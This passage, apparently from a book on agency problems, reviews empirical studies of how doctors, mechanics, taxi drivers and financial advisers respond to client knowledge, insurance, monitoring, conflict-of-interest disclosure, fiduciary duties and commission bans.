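Doctors' choice of better hospitals or obstetricians doesn't seem to explain the whole gap in caesarean rates. The gap was still 1.7 points when Johnson and Rehavi compared mothers within the same hospital. In Texas, where later records named the obstetrician, it was 2.5 points among patients of the same obstetrician, though that estimate is less certain. Johnson and Rehavi could also look up most of the Texas doctors' specialties. Doctors who worked in surgery, anaesthetics or a field involved in childbirth had a caesarean rate 4.1 points below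 that of other mothers, while the difference for doctors in less relevant fields was about one point. This suggests that obstetricians weren't just being polite to colleagues, since politeness should have benefited doctors in all specialties equally.

About 15% of the California births were in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides care itself. Nearly all its doctors earned salaries, medical groups that stayed under budget could earn extra, and the insurer bore the cost of each operation. So an extra caesarean there cost money instead of bringing it in.

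| Share of births by caesarean | Mothers who were doctors | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Most hospitals, where surgery paid more | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| HMO-owned hospitals, where surgery cost more | 31.0% | 26.1% |

After adjustment for age, health and other differences, mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate 4.9 percentage points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere. The rate for doctors was about the same in both. But only 520 doctors gave birth in the HMO's hospitals, so the true difference for them could be as much as four points in either direction.

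The doctors also seem to have got better care. Outside the HMO's hospitals, severe tears and infections were each about 1.2 percentage points less common among doctors than among other mothers, and the doctors' babies were slightly less likely to need a breathing tube. It is harder to say whether the HMO's hospitals operated too little. Severe tears and heavy bleeding were more common among ordinary mothers there, but more of these mothers also avoided major abdominal surgery.

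Johnson and Rehavi say they can't rule out professional courtesy as an explanation. They argue that it would have to mean extra attention, since hospital bills for patients who were doctors were, if anything, lower. Extra attention could also explain why the gap reversed in the HMO's hospitals, because an obstetrician who takes more care with a colleague will avoid both needless operations and harmful delays. The differences between specialties are the better evidence that the patient's knowledge mattered.

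### Why looking informed helps

An obstetrician often has to guess how much a patient knows. Johnson and Rehavi's model shows why even a modest chance that she knows a lot can restrain the advice. Suppose a patient falls short of needing a caesarean by some distance *d*, and the doctor earns *m* more by operating. The doctor thinks there is a probability *p* that the patient knows her own condition. An uninformed patient accepts whatever the doctor recommends, so recommending surgery brings in *m* with probability 1 − *p*. An informed patient refuses, and is displeased by an amount *d* when good advice would have pleased her by *d*. If the doctor values a patient's satisfaction as much as money, the recommendation costs 2*d* with probability *p*. The doctor breaks even where

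*d* = *m*(1 − *p*) / 2*p*

and recommends needless surgery to everyone closer to the threshold than that. With a one in four chance that the patient is informed, the doctor's threshold is off by 1.5*m*. With an even chance it is off by 0.5*m*, so two thirds of the distortion has gone. If operating loses money, *m* is negative and the same formula gives too few operations.

Patients who know nothing benefit from this too, as long as the doctor can't tell them apart from those who do. They may also gain by sounding informed. Currie, Lin and Zhang, in *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, tested this in China by sending pairs of trained patients with identical flu-like complaints to the same doctor. Both described their symptoms, but one also asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. The patients who asked got fewer antibiotics and cheaper prescriptions,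 and the doctors told them more about side effects. But the conversations went less well, so seeming informed can hurt a patient who needs the doctor's goodwill.

### Does medical knowledge help in general?

Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) report less encouraging results in *Is Great Information Good Enough?* They used records from the American military's health system to compare the care doctors receive as patients with the care similar patients who aren't doctors receive. The comparison covered a range of treatments, including some that experts recommend and some that they consider wasteful. Doctors got only slightly better care, and not on every measure. Frakes and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what patient education can achieve, since it won't teach patients as much as doctors know.

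The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The caesarean study also found only a small improvement, a rate of 27% instead of 29%. Military doctors earn salaries, so there is less bias for the patient's knowledge to correct. And when a diabetic misses a routine test, it is probably because somebody forgot, which can happen even if the patient knows why the test matters. Expert knowledge should help most when the agent gains from bad advice and the client has to decide on the spot, and both are true of an unplanned caesarean.

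### When the doctor profits from the drug

In Chinese hospitals, researchers had an unusually direct way to vary how much a doctor gained from prescribing drugs. In 2010 most of these hospitals could sell drugs at 15% above the wholesale price, and a doctor's bonus often depended on the hospital's revenue. Drug companies also paid some doctors kickbacks. But a doctor generally earned nothing from a prescription if the patient bought the drugs elsewhere.

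Currie, Lin and Meng had trained patients visit doctors and report the symptoms of a viral sore throat, which antibiotics can't cure. Some patients said they would buy their medicine at an outside pharmacy, so the doctor could not profit from prescribing it. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of such experiments, reports that this cut the share of visits ending in an antibiotic prescription from 85% to 14%. From this and other variations in the patients' script, Currie, Lin and Meng concluded that profit explains far more of the overuse of antibiotics than patients' demands do.

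Part of the fall may have come from doctors refusing to prescribe anything, even drugs the patient needs, to patients who plan to buy elsewhere. Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, had to leave some Beijing hospitals out of a similar experiment, in some cases because they would not issue a prescription unless the patient paid for the drugs there. But a fall of 71 points is large enough that the profit motive could still explain much of it. Lu also reports that in the work of Currie and her co-authors, removing the doctor's profit had a stronger effect than giving the patient more knowledge.

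### When someone else pays

Lu's own experiment also tested whether it matters who pays. In the summer of 2010, Lu and an assistant made 196 visits to top-rated Beijing hospitals, posing as relatives of a patient who lived in another region, which is a common kind of consultation in China. On each visit they carried test results for one of two patients. One was a 66-year-old man with high blood sugar, high blood pressure and slightly raised triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The first two conditions called for drugs, but under medical guidelines the triglycerides did not. The other patient, aged 65, was already taking an expensive brand-name drug for blood pressure, but it wasn't working well enough.

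Lu randomly varied whether the patient had government insurance and whether the relative planned to buy the drugs at the hospital or in the patient's home town. The hospitals did not check whether patients had this insurance, because patients paid the full bill first and claimed the money back later.

| | Doctor could profit | Doctor could not profit |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of drugs for diabetes and blood pressure, insured | 425 yuan | 325 yuan |
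| The same, uninsured | 299 yuan | 307 yuan |
| Share given the unneeded triglyceride drug, insured | 64% | 28% |
| The same, uninsured | 40% | 40% |

When the doctor could profit from the sale, the full prescription averaged 522 yuan (about $77) for insured patients, 43% more than the 365 yuan for uninsured ones. Insured patients got more drugs, and a larger share of them were expensive brands. When the doctor earned nothing from the sale, insurance made no clear difference to the cost. It should have raised the cost there too if doctors were prescribing more out of kindness, because insured patients can afford better drugs.

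Lu assumes that insured patients paid about 15% of the bill themselves, or 78 yuan of 522, so they paid much less out of pocket than the uninsured even though their bills were larger. The uninsured knew no more about medicine, but a doctor whose prescription cost them too much might lose the sale. That risk seems to have been enough to protect them, since their drugs cost about the same whether or not the doctor profited.

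The result for the triglyceride drug is weaker. With 25 visits in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 64% and 40% about one time in sixteen. Among the uninsured, 40% of doctors prescribed the drug even when they earned nothing by it, so a good part of the overprescribing must come from habit or honest error. Lu also made about half of the visits in person, knowing what the experiment was meant to test. The fixed script and written test results limit how much this could have biased the results, but they don't rule it out.

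Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) found a still larger effect in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*. They took computers with a simple, known fault to about 60 repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 for ordinary customers, and more than 80% higher for customers who mentioned that insurance would cover it. Most of the difference came from charges for unnecessary parts and for hours nobody had worked. When the researchers surveyed repair shops about the higher bills, the shops' main explanation was that insured customers care less about keeping the cost down.

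The third experiment, reported in Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (2017), took place in Athens taxis. Passengers who told the driver that their employer would reimburse the fare were about 13% more likely than other passengers to pay more than the ride should have cost. Drivers mainly inflated the bill rather than taking longer routes. A detour uses time and petrol, while a false surcharge costs the driver nothing if the passenger doesn't object. The customers in these experiments followed a script and asked for nothing extra, so the sellers alone were responsible for the higher bills. Economists usually worry instead that insured customers will be careless with the insurer's money.

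When payers try to control one part of the bill, another part may grow. Wu (2019), in *Physician agency in China*, studied doctors who had to reduce drugs as a share of patients' total spending. They prescribed fewer drugs but increased spending on everything else, so the total stayed the same. For example, if half of a 1,000 yuan bill is for drugs, a doctor can bring the drug share down to 40% by replacing 100 yuan of drugs with 100 yuan of tests. Wu found this shift only among insured patients, which again suggests that doctors expect patients who pay for themselves to resist. China later abolished the 15% drug mark-up in public hospitals, which, according to *The VIP Effect in Medicine*, also shifted hospitals' incentives away from drugs and towards other services.

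### Strangers in Athens

An earlier experiment in Athens separated the effect of not knowing the route from that of not knowing the fare system. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter arranged 348 taxi rides on which passengers posed as locals, Greeks from another part of the country or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who didn't know the city, whether or not they were Greek. Manipulated bills, such as those with a surcharge that didn't apply, went mostly to foreigners, who were unlikely to know the Greek tariff.

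The drivers therefore cheated each kind of passenger in the way that passenger was least likely to notice. A Greek visitor who knew the tariff could check the bill and still pay for an unnecessarily long route. The garage in the earlier example switches from overcharging to overtreatment for the same reason.

### Does the hope of repeat business help?

A client who can't judge a repair may still have some power over the garage, because they can choose whether to return. Schneider (2012) tested this in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* by taking a car with known defects to 40 American garages. He told some that he was about to move away and let others believe that he might become a regular customer.

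The garages did badly in both cases. They recommended unnecessary repairs in roughly a quarter of visits, and far more often they missed defects that needed fixing. The prospect of repeat business lowered the inspection fee but did not clearly improve the advice. That makes sense if customers can compare fees but can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. The missed defects also suggest that many mechanics were careless or incompetent, since a greedy mechanic would have wanted to find them and charge for the repairs.

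### Tracking the driver

Uber passengers don't have to know the way to spot a detour, because the app records each trip, shows the route on a map and makes it easy to complain afterwards. Like taxi drivers, Uber drivers earned more on longer trips, so they had a reason to take detours, but they were more likely to get caught.

In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (2018), Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi compared New York taxi trips with Uber trips that had the same start, destination and time of day. On metered airport routes, taxi drivers drove 8% further on average than Uber drivers, and further still when the passenger was probably from out of town. New York taxis then charged $2.50 a mile, so an 8% detour on a ten-mile trip added $2 to the fare. The longer routes generally took more time, so the drivers weren't choosing them to avoid traffic.

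The difference between taxi and Uber drivers disappeared on airport trips with a flat fare, where a detour would only have taken the driver more time. It also disappeared on short trips within Manhattan, where a driver can quickly find another passenger and collect a new starting charge, which is worth more than the fare for a few extra blocks. These results count against two other explanations, that taxi drivers had worse navigation equipment or that Uber attracted more honest people. Drivers who were bad at navigating would have taken detours on those trips too.

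The comparison doesn't show which of Uber's tools caused the difference, because passengers got the map, the ratings and the complaints system together. All three depend on there being a right answer, which anyone can check by comparing the driver's route with the shortest one on a map, even if they weren't in the car. There is no comparable standard for a slow labour, and experts would still disagree about whether the operation was necessary even with a complete record of the birth.

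When the right answer is known in advance, an inspector can check in the client's place. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* describes a randomised trial in private Chinese clinics, which often charge nothing for a consultation and earn most of their income from drug sales. The researchers told some clinics that a mystery shopper would visit. Those clinics became less likely to prescribe any drugs, although nobody had changed their pay or given them feedback. The effect differed between types of drug. Prescribing less often is an improvement only if the clinics mostly gave up drugs that patients didn't need.

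### Which knowledge protects?

Prices are the easiest thing for a client to learn, and knowing them protects against false bills, but not against a detour or a needless operation charged at the correct price. A client who knows what they need is better protected, but few people can learn enough. Going to medical school reduced a patient's risk of a caesarean by about two percentage points, and insurance buyers in India who said they had shopped around were asked for about the same premium as other buyers. Asking one well-chosen question takes less effort and seems to help, though it might stop working if every patient learned to ask it.

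Checking afterwards can protect clients who know nothing, even if someone else does the checking, provided that somebody keeps a record the agent can't alter and has a standard to compare it with. This is now easy for a taxi ride, but checking a repair or a prescription takes a second expert or a planted case like Schneider's car.

When a third party pays, the client has much less reason to use this knowledge. A repair shop's customer doesn't mind a bill that the insurer will pay, and the insurer isn't there to see the work. Making clients pay more themselves would restore some restraint, but it would also lead some patients to go without drugs they need. The insurer could do the checking instead, since it sees enough bills to notice a shop whose repairs always take twice as long as everyone else's. Lu reports that insurance authorities in China had little ability to monitor the quality of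 care and paid doctors for each service, just as uninsured patients did.

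## Does it help to tell clients about the conflict?

Few patients can learn enough medicine to check a doctor's advice, but a law can make the doctor disclose who else is paying. Regulators and advisers both like disclosure, partly because it lets everyone go on earning money as before. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two ways it could help. Clients who know about a conflict can give the advice less weight, and agents who expect this can avoid conflicts. Earlier research on health and safety warnings found that any benefit usually came from changes in the firms' behaviour rather than the readers'.

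Even a perfectly rational client has difficulty discounting biased advice. In the earlier garage example, an owner who knew about the mechanic's bias ended up further from the right amount than one who simply trusted the mechanic. Crawford and Sobel's model implies that telling a trusting owner about the bias helps only if the bias exceeds $433, the owner's typical error without advice. The model assumes the mechanic feels no guilt and the owner calculates correctly.

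### Advisers who disclosed exaggerated more

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins. Clients saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value, earning up to $5 for accuracy. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and sent the client a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the client was accurate, and others when the client guessed too high. In one of the groups with a conflict, a note in large type under the suggestion told the client how the adviser earned money. The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, which has the same title.

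| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between those suggestions and the clients' guesses grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could be due to chance. The clients' guesses were less accurate with disclosure, and that difference is statistically significant. The clients also earned less, though that result is borderline.

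The jars of coins were worth $18.16 on average and almost everyone undervalued them, which makes the result harder to interpret. Clients who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right on average, but their guesses were more scattered, so their errors were larger. Cain describes a second experiment that avoids this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses, because participants could judge house prices better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. Clients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more than they had with the coins, and each kept the same adviser for four rounds. They still earned less than clients who didn't know, according to Loewenstein and colleagues.

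After disclosing a conflict, advisers may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty once they have warned the client. Cain and his co-authors tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and called the second *moral licensing*. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less, apparently because they feared clients would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. People judged it less unethical to mislead a client if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

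Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same harm with a different task. Clients estimated the number of filled dots in a large grid after seeing only nine of its 900 positions, while their advisers knew the answer was 409. Advisers overstated the number by 29 on average when their conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it. Clients who learned of the conflict reported less trust in the advice, but they overestimated by 100 dots, compared with 14 for clients who did not learn of it. The clients had almost no other information, so distrusting the advice could not by itself make their estimates more accurate.

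Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works better when clients get feedback, when they can punish dishonest advisers or when professional norms apply. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The Canadian fund advisers, by contrast, believed in the funds they recommended and owned similar ones themselves. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar market a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

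### Clients who feel obliged to comply

Disclosure can also harm clients who can see for themselves that the advice is bad. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, clients chose between two rolls of a die after seeing the list of prizes for each. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred roll A, but the adviser won a prize only if the client chose roll B. Among clients advised to choose B, 53% did so when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict and 81% when the adviser had to disclose it. With larger prizes, disclosure raised the share from 36% to 82%.

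Clients who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about refusing it. Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a beggar's request, since both sides now know that refusing will cost the adviser money. A client may also worry that refusing will look like an accusation of corruption. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) studied this worry in three medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money.

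The pressure depended on who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser was watching. In one experiment, 92% of clients followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. When the disclosure came in the client's written instructions instead, 72% followed the advice if the adviser knew the client had been told, and 47% if the adviser did not know. In another experiment, 88% followed the advice in front of the adviser, but 50% stuck with it when they could reconsider after the adviser had left. Even among clients who made their only decision in private, 59% followed the bad advice after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one.

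Some clients may have been generous. By choosing roll B, they gave up prizes that people in the pilot valued at about $20 more, and they let an adviser who would otherwise get nothing choose either roll. But generosity doesn't easily explain why so many of them changed their minds as soon as the adviser left. A client with $50,000 of retirement savings has far more to lose and might refuse more readily. Sah and colleagues did raise the stakes, but only to a top prize of $50.

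Disclosure can even increase trust. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018), by Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and found the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker among readers who stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

### Borrowers who picked the dearer loan

American mortgage lenders used to pay brokers a *yield spread premium* for arranging a loan at an above-standard interest rate. The broker could keep this money or use it to lower the borrower's upfront costs. In 2002 the US housing department proposed that brokers disclose the payment. *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004) tested the idea for the Federal Trade Commission by showing about 500 recent borrowers the costs of two hypothetical loans.

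When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of borrowers who saw only the costs recognized that it was. Among those who also saw the broker's premium, 63% to 72% did, depending on the wording. At most 3% of those who saw only the costs said they would choose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% to 27% of those who also saw the premium. When the two loans cost the same, about 60% of those who saw the premium still picked one, and at least three quarters of them picked the loan without the premium. Some borrowers may have counted the premium as an extra charge, although the costs on the form already reflected it.

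Nobody gave any advice in this test, so neither moral licensing nor embarrassment can explain the result. The proposed rule also applied only to brokers, although a direct lender could earn just as much from an identical loan. But the disclosure was easy to notice because the test forms were shorter than real ones, and many real borrowers would have missed it. The brokers were also hypothetical, so the test couldn't show whether the rule would lead brokers to offer better loans.

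Lacko and Pappalardo recommended showing borrowers the loan's cost more clearly instead. They later tested a redesigned form on 819 borrowers. National Mortgage News' *FTC mortgage disclosures inadequate* reports that 80% of those who saw the new form answered at least 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% of those who saw the existing one.

### When advisers can avoid the conflict

The advisers in the coin, house and die experiments could not turn down the pay that created their conflict. Sah and Loewenstein repeated their dot experiment but let advisers choose between earning $5 if the client was accurate and $10 if the client overestimated by at least 100 dots. The conflicted pay was chosen by 63% of advisers when their choice would stay hidden, but by only 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of clients who got the number right rose from 14% to 35%.

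In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, mandatory disclosure cut the share who took the conflicted pay from 39% to 16%, and the share of clients who estimated accurately rose from 30% to 51%. Clients gained because fewer advisers had a conflict, since those who did exaggerated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, but the researchers told clients whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Clients rarely get such a notice outside a laboratory.

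Advisers in these two experiments gave up little money by refusing the conflicted pay. In the first, those who refused it earned $1.79 on average, and those who took it earned $3.33. A doctor can turn down a drug company's lunch, but a fund salesperson who lives on commissions would have to change jobs to refuse them.

### Public records of payments to doctors

In 2009 Massachusetts required drug companies to publicly disclose their payments to doctors. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescriptions by 5,730 doctors there and in four other states over four years. Massachusetts doctors cut back on brand-name drugs relative to the others, especially those who had prescribed a lot of them before. The decline began before the state had released any data, so it can't have been caused by patients reading the data. Some doctors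 apparently changed their habits to avoid looking biased.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that the fall was about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions, among doctors at the state's academic medical centres. Doctors who accepted the most from drug companies showed no clear change.

*Let the Sunshine In* compares doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and finds that prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics also fell. But the early figures in University of Michigan IHPI's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* show that prescriptions for generic versions fell too, by 32% to 46%. Makers of generics rarely pay doctors, so the disclosure law gave doctors little reason to avoid them. The researchers suggest that doctors who felt watched may have prescribed too little. A fall that large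 could also mean that something else changed in Massachusetts.

Two earlier disclosure laws, which Maine and West Virginia passed in 2004, had little effect. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues studied prescriptions for statins and antidepressants in both states (American Medical News, 2012). The direction of the results depended on the comparison state. Maine's use of brand-name antidepressants rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to New Hampshire but fell slightly relative to Rhode Island, according to HealthExec's *AIM*.

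The federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act extended disclosure to the whole country. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the public could look them up from September 2014. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (2026) cites studies linking the law to fewer brand-name prescriptions, but only for certain drugs and regions. In 2021 the law expanded to cover payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

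Companies may also respond to disclosure by making each payment less conspicuous. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that public disclosure was associated with more payments to orthopaedic surgeons, mostly for food and drink, but a lower median value. Smaller payments are an improvement only if many small ones influence a surgeon less than one large one.

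### When disclosure is likely to work

For public disclosure to work, the agent has to care what the people reading it think. A doctor's colleagues and employer can look up drug-company payments and judge whether they seem excessive, which a patient in the consulting room can hardly do. Public disclosure also doesn't require the patient to do anything. But the rule has to cover every way of earning the money, or agents will switch to products it leaves out, as the Indian insurance agents did.

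Before agents decide whether to accept a payment, they need to know that they will have to disclose it. Clients need to hear about the payment before they commit, preferably from someone other than the agent. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that patients should think about some decisions, such as whether to join a clinical trial, at home. American home buyers now sign a contract stating their agent's fee, which at least gives them a chance to negotiate it.

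A borrower comparing two loans needs to know their total costs. Knowing the broker's pay helps the borrower decide how far to trust the broker, but it doesn't show which loan is cheaper.

A warning also does little for a client who has no other source of advice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, and gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. But the second opinion helped only when both pieces of advice arrived together, both were honestly labeled, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Most clients have to pay for a second opinion, and subtle bias is harder to spot.

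Publicity doesn't deter doctors who keep accepting large payments after the register opens. Chao and Larkin suggest that stopping them may require an outright ban.

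## Do loyalty duties, commission bans and misconduct records change behaviour?

Disclosure rules still let agents take payments that give them a reason to act against the client. Lawmakers can go further by requiring agents to put the client first or by banning those payments. They can also publish agents' past misconduct and hope that employers and clients will avoid the offenders.

### Annuity sales on two sides of a border

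In every US state, registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Brokers who sell similar products owe one only in some states, where judges have imposed it through *common law*, the law built up through court decisions. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this difference to study deferred annuities, which invest the buyer's money for some years before paying out an income. They compared sales on either side of state borders, where clients are similar but brokers' duties differ. Registered advisers served as a comparison group because their duty is the same on both sides.

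The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On Elaine Toffel's annuities that would be $1,625 a year, compared with charges of $26,000. But 0.25 points is an average over all clients, including those who would have got a decent annuity anyway, so clients who avoided a bad one because of the duty probably gained much more.

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. Opponents of fiduciary rules often argue that the rules mainly add legal, insurance and paperwork costs, which drive firms out whether their advice is good or bad. Supporters argue that a duty makes bad advice in particular more expensive to give, because clients can sue over it. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found both. In their simulations, every further tightening of the duty improved the advice, which there would be less reason to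 expect if the duty worked only by raising the cost of doing business.

An earlier draft by Bhattacharya and colleagues reports that the duty did not reduce the volume of annuities sold, so the remaining firms apparently took over the business. Volume is an imperfect measure of access to advice, though, because firms could turn away people with small savings and still sell as much in total by selling more to richer ones.

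### A rule that changed sales before it took effect

Variable annuities that cost the client more usually pay the broker more. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated that sales of these annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. They then looked at what happened when the US labor department proposed a fiduciary duty for advice on retirement savings, the rule Perez was arguing for when he told the Toffels' story.

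The department proposed the rule in April 2015 and completed it a year later. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that sales of all variable annuities fell by 19% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, from $32 billion to $26 billion. Sales of high-expense ones fell by 52%. Investors' average expenses fell by 10%, according to ThinkAdvisor (2020). Nobody had to obey the rule yet, so firms were changing what they sold in anticipation. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

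Comparing one year with the next is weaker evidence than comparing two sides of a border. For example, the fall in share prices in early 2016 may have reduced demand for all variable annuities, but it would not explain why sales of the expensive ones fell so much further. Insurers also began to offer relatively more low-cost annuities, which is consistent with a response to the rule.

The effect on people who would have bought the missing $6 billion is less clear, since those who left the money in a bank account may have been no better off. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors gained overall, but that estimate depends on their model of what investors want.

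A duty also needs somebody to enforce it. In 2012 the federal government handed oversight of medium-sized investment advisers to the states, while larger firms stayed under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The advisers' fiduciary duty did not change. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) found that client complaints against the firms moved to state oversight rose by 30 to 40% relative to the larger firms. Complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources.

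### Asking bankers about their oath

Since 2015, everyone who works at a Dutch bank has had to take a ceremonial oath that includes a promise to "make the customer's interests central". In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2021) tested whether reminding advisers of the oath improves their advice. They sent 51 trained auditors to 201 branches of two large banks between August 2019 and March 2020.

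The auditors said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and were thinking of borrowing the money. They also had €12,000 in savings and no plans for it. A Dutch institute that advises households on budgeting recommends that such a person keep about €3,800 in reserve, which leaves enough for the car. The loan would cost far more in interest than the savings earned, so a loyal adviser would have suggested using the savings.

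After each visit, the auditor rated from 0 to 6 how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and, separately, the savings. In 67 visits the auditor simply described the situation, and in 31 of these (46.3%) the adviser recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. In another 67 visits the auditor first mentioned the oath and asked what it was for, and the adviser favoured the loan in 20 of these (29.9%). In the remaining visits the auditor complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests. That question made no clear difference to the recommendations.

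The size of the effect is uncertain because, with 67 visits in each group, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, as large as the effect itself. Many of the advisers who stopped pushing the loan became neutral instead of recommending the savings. Advisers may also have worried about a complaint, since a client who asks about the oath might know where to report a breach. Weitzel and Kirchler doubt this because complaints rarely have consequences. In 2019 the disciplinary body ruled on 21 cases, while about 87,000 bank employees had taken the oath. But advisers may not have known how rare rulings were.

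Nearly half of the advisers still favoured a loan the client did not need, although all of them had taken the oath. Because there were no advisers who had not taken it, the experiment does not show what effect the oath had. Before the results were known, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch policy experts, including staff of the central bank and the finance ministry, to predict them. The experts expected 63% of advisers to push the loan, which was too high, but they also expected both kinds of question to help. A sample of 502 working people guessed 45%, almost exactly right, and did not expect the general question about clients' interests to work. Weitzel and Kirchler also cite an earlier audit in a Dutch bank by Harms (2018), which found that an ethics training course had no effect on the advice.

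### Banning commissions in Britain and the Netherlands

The Netherlands had banned commissions for financial advisers in 2013, as Weitzel and Kirchler note, so the Dutch advisers were not pushing loans to earn commission. But the bank still earned interest and fees on every loan, and a bank can set sales targets without paying advisers for each sale. Some advisers may also have gone along with customers who came in asking for a loan, much as the Boston advisers went along with clients who held too much of their employer's stock.

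Britain's ban on commissions for investment advice began on 31 December 2012, one day before the Dutch ban. Clients in both countries then had to pay advisers directly. The British reform also required advisers to have better qualifications, so its effects can't be attributed to the ban alone. The Dutch ban at first covered products such as mortgages and life insurance. In 2014 the government extended it to investment services, including those for people who invest without advice.

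In 2014 the consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the British reform for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It found that advisers were selling fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or nothing, such as index funds. Product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions, but advice had become more expensive for some clients, so a client's total bill did not necessarily fall.

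Some British advisers evidently changed their recommendations once their pay changed, even though the Canadian advisers' sincere belief in active funds suggested that a ban would have little effect. The new training may have contributed to this change, though, and index funds were also becoming cheaper and more popular in countries without a ban. The same trend makes the Dutch results hard to interpret. A 2018 evaluation for the Dutch finance ministry was broadly favourable, but it had no similar country without a ban for comparison.

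The main objection to these bans is that they create an *advice gap*, in which people with small savings can no longer get advice they would have wanted. Suppose that advising any client takes £1,000 of work. That cost is 0.5% of savings for a client with £200,000, but 10% for one with £10,000. Under a 3% commission, the adviser would earn £6,000 from the first client and £300 from the second, so the richer client would in effect pay for part of the poorer one's advice. After a ban, the adviser has to ask the second client for £1,000, and most people in that position will say no.

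There are signs that this happened in Britain. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the FCA published in 2016, reported that the share of advice firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers around the time of the ban, though some had left earlier. In the FCA's 2024 survey, only about 9% of adults had received regulated financial advice in the past year. Europe Economics found that most advisers were willing to take on more clients, so the problem seems to have been the price small savers would pay more than a shortage of advisers. The FCA has since written rules for a simpler service, *targeted support*, in which firms suggest options to groups of customers with similar needs.

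As in Oregon, small savers need advice less if they have a good default investment. British employers began automatically enrolling workers in pensions in 2012, just before the ban, but savings outside a pension have no such default. The Dutch record is less discouraging for supporters of bans, but many Dutch consumers have also been reluctant to pay for advice.

Losing advice can also raise the price of some products. In Boehm's model of a commission ban in an annuity market, retirees made worse choices without advice, and annuities became more expensive because a larger share of buyers were people who would live long and cost the insurer more. These losses cancelled out the gain from removing biased advice. The result comes from a model rather than an actual ban, and annuities are unusual because the seller's costs depend so much on who buys them.

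### Car dealers who set the interest rate

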